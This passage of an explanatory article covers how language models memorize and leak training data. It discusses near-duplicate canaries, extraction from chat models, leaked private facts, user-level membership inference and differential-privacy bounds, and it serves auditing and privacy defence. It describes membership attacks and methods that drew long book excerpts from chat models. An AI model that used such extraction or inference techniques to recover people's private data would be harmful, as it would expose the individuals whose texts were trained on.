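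The result applies to text that a model writes without a prompt. It doesn't show how much someone who already had the first half of a document could extract.

The paper also reports that membership scores do no better than chance on generated passages that occur only once in the training data. This is roughly true of the AUC, but at an FPR of 0.1%, the comparison with a reference model found 10% of these passages, 100 times what guessing would find.

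### Altered copies that stay in the data

Removing exact repeats leaves copies that differ by a few words. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such copies contribute to memorization. They generated 200 canaries of 100 tokens each and flipped a coin to decide whether to plant each one. In a collection of public-domain books, they planted each chosen canary once in its original form, along with nine altered copies. Then they trained an existing model further on the books and ran a membership attack on the original canaries.

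To interpret the attack's AUC, they repeated the experiment with exact copies and looked for the number of copies that gave the same AUC. From this they calculated what one altered copy is worth:

value of an altered copy = (equivalent number of exact copies − 1) / 9.

The subtraction removes the one exact copy that was always present. In one run, canaries whose altered copies each had ten tokens replaced were as easy to detect as canaries with 6.36 exact copies. Each altered copy was therefore worth 5.36/9, or about 0.60 of an exact one. These are the averages over five runs for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters:

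| Tokens replaced in each altered copy | AUC | Value of one altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 |

Models from Google, Microsoft and Meta gave similar results. When the researchers kept every word in place but inserted one random token after every 20, a copy still had 0.83 times the effect of an exact copy. No two of those copies share a run of 50 tokens, so the usual deduplication would have kept them all.

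Such copies are common in at least some kinds of text. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a large collection whose creators had already removed near-identical documents. They estimated that each sequence also had about 4,000 altered copies within 14 edits. They then simulated removing every copy that shared a run of 50 tokens with the original, which left about 2,500 copies within 20 edits of each sequence. In their experiments, a copy 20 edits away contributed more than 0.3 times as much to memorization as an exact copy.

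Multiplying these numbers to equate the remaining copies with 750 exact ones isn't justified, because the experiments used only nine altered copies at a time and don't show whether the effects of thousands would add up. The 100 sequences were also chosen because they are repeated so often, and the researchers don't expect a random sequence to have nearly as many altered copies. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) found that almost 30% of repeated sequences in the Pile had at least one altered copy with no more than four tokens replaced.

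Much of this text follows a template. For example, SlimPajama contains a series of Wikipedia pages about French communes that differ in little except the name and a few facts. In an insurer's standard letters, the parts that change would be the customers' names and illnesses. Thousands of such letters would help the model memorize the template, but not necessarily the details of any one customer. The AUC covers all 100 tokens of a canary together, so it can't distinguish memorization of the template from memorization of those details.

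The membership attack also doesn't show directly that the model will reproduce more text. To check this, the researchers gave a larger GPT-Neo model the first half of each canary and compared its continuation with the second half. The average BLEU score was 0.06 after a single copy, 0.17 with nine altered copies, each with ten tokens replaced, and 0.31 with ten exact copies. Altered copies therefore made the canaries easier to reproduce as well as to detect, although most continuations were still far from the original.

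An auditor who plants canaries needs to account for deduplication. If the auditor plants 16 identical copies of each canary and the developer then deduplicates the data, most of the copies may be removed before training. The canaries will then have low exposure, while a real address that occurs in 16 slightly different signatures stays in the data. Planting some canaries with small variations would test for leakage from such near-duplicates.

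### Chat training

Training a model to act as a chat assistant can also lower its extraction rate, because an assistant given the beginning of a document may respond with a summary or a question instead of continuing the text. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that chat models that seemed not to reproduce training text under ordinary prompts still retained it. More recently, Reisner reported in *AI's Memorization Crisis* that researchers at Stanford and Yale had obtained long book excerpts from four companies' models, including nearly all of *The Great Gatsby* from Anthropic's Claude.

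A low extraction rate from a chat model shows only how it responds to the prompts in the test. To learn what chat training removed, a developer can compare the probability the model assigns to the true continuation before and after that training. This works even if the chat model doesn't output the text when prompted. A developer might expect little change, because in the OLMo 2 experiment most of the effect of training on a document survived post-training.

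### A private fact in other words

Suppose a doctor's letter in the training data reads "Anna Berg has been taking lithium since March", and a user learns from the model that Berg is being treated for bipolar disorder. Even a near-verbatim extraction rate would miss this leak, because the model has revealed the most sensitive thing in the letter without repeating any of its phrases.

The experiments with altered copies can't show how often this happens. Shilov and colleagues also tried paraphrases, which had only 0.13 to 0.34 times the effect of an exact copy. Paraphrases that shared more wording with the canary had more effect. The researchers conclude that models memorize wording much more than meaning. But their attack scored the model on the canary's exact wording, so a model that had learned a fact from the paraphrases and would state it in new words could still get a low score.

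Savine's (2024) thesis on models fine-tuned with medical text, *AI Safety*, lists several looser tests. A tester can search the output for particular keywords, compare its word frequencies with those of the original text, or have another language model judge whether it restates the original. All of these tests can give wrong results. The word "lithium" is likely to appear in any text about psychiatry, and language-model judges make mistakes.

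Personal-information extraction is a narrower test that researchers have tried at scale. It counts the names, addresses and similar details in a model's output that also occur in its training data, so it can detect a leaked name even in an otherwise new sentence. In 2023, Nils Lukas and colleagues ran it on versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on court cases, emails and reviews of health services. Even models trained with differential privacy for individual sentences leaked about 3% of these details. A match may be a common name that appeared by chance, and a name alone doesn't reveal the person's diagnosis.

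An auditor could test for leaked facts directly by planting them like canaries. Suppose the auditor adds letters about 200 invented patients to the training data, giving each patient one of 20 illnesses at random, and later asks the model to choose each patient's illness from the list. Guessing would get about ten right, give or take three. If the model gets 40 right, it has leaked information about the patients, even if it never repeats a phrase from the letters.

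### Details scattered over many texts

A person's employer may appear in one document, their village in another and their illness in a third. No single document identifies the person as a patient, but someone who combines them might. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, gives a similar workplace example. One colleague asks a chatbot to improve an email about a confidential project, another asks it to rewrite some slides, and a third asks for talking points. If the company behind the chatbot trains on these conversations, a search for repeated passages might find nothing to remove.

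Shilov and colleagues cut copies of a canary into 20-token pieces and scattered them through the training data. When they attacked the whole canary, a scattered copy had 0.48 times the effect of an exact copy. This rose to 0.83 when the pieces stayed together with one random token between them. The difference suggests how much the model gains from seeing the pieces in one place.

The scattered pieces had no connection in the training data, so the 0.48 shows only that the model had memorized some of them. Documents about a real person usually share a name, which could help a model connect them, but the experiment doesn't test this. An auditor could check by planting an invented person's details in separate documents, then asking the model a question that requires details from two of the documents.

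### Whether a person's data was used at all

Even if a model fine-tuned on the emails of 1,000 employees doesn't memorize any single email, someone might still be able to tell that a particular employee's emails were in the training data. Researchers call this user-level inference. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and co-authors tested an attack that does this. The attacker collects several texts by the person, measures how much lower the fine-tuned model's loss is than a reference model's on each text, and averages the differences. If the average difference is large, the developer probably trained on the person's writing. On some datasets the attack was almost always right.

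An attacker can infer that a person's emails were in the training data by using other emails from the same person, because the model may have learned the person's favourite phrases, topics and signature. An extraction test would find nothing, because the model doesn't have to reproduce any text. The attack's success would count as an error in an ordinary membership test, because the emails it flags were not in the training data. User-level inference has the same weakness as other pooled tests. The average difference may be large just because the person writes like colleagues whose emails were in the training data, so the attacker needs to compare the person with similar people whose emails the developer didn't use.

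Differential privacy protects against this attack only if it covers all of a person's texts together. Kandpal and colleagues point out that near-duplicates can have a large combined effect even when the guarantee limits the influence of each one. The same is true of one person's emails. If the guarantee covers single emails and a person wrote *k* of them, the bound becomes

TPR ≤ *e*^(*k*ε) × FPR.

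With ε = 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the upper bound on the true-positive rate is 0.16% for a person with one email and 14.8% for a person with ten.

### When exact matching is enough

Exact matching has advantages over these looser tests. It is fast, since 10,000 lookups in the filter built by Ippolito and colleagues took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core. Two testers with the same model, prompts and data will get the same count, whereas a BLEU threshold or a judge's opinion is open to dispute. For long sequences, exact matching is rarely wrong, as the matched comparison on Wikipedia passages showed. Ippolito and colleagues still recommend it as a quick test for obvious memorization.

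Testing for exact copies is enough for someone who only needs to prove that a model can reproduce a particular document. One long exact match is usually sufficient proof, unless the passage is a template or a list. The test also suits developers comparing two training runs of the same model, as long as neither run has a defence aimed at exact copies.

Exact matching is also the right test for a secret that is useless unless every character is correct. Kandpal and colleagues chose it for this reason, giving social security numbers as their example. The tester should search for the secret alone instead of requiring the whole suffix to match. Removing spaces and dashes before the comparison avoids missing a number that the model has formatted differently.

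An extraction rate of zero is much weaker evidence of no leakage than a positive rate is of leakage, especially after a developer has installed a filter. To make a zero informative, the developer should also report the rate with the filter off, and check the filtered outputs for near-copies and for private facts in any wording.
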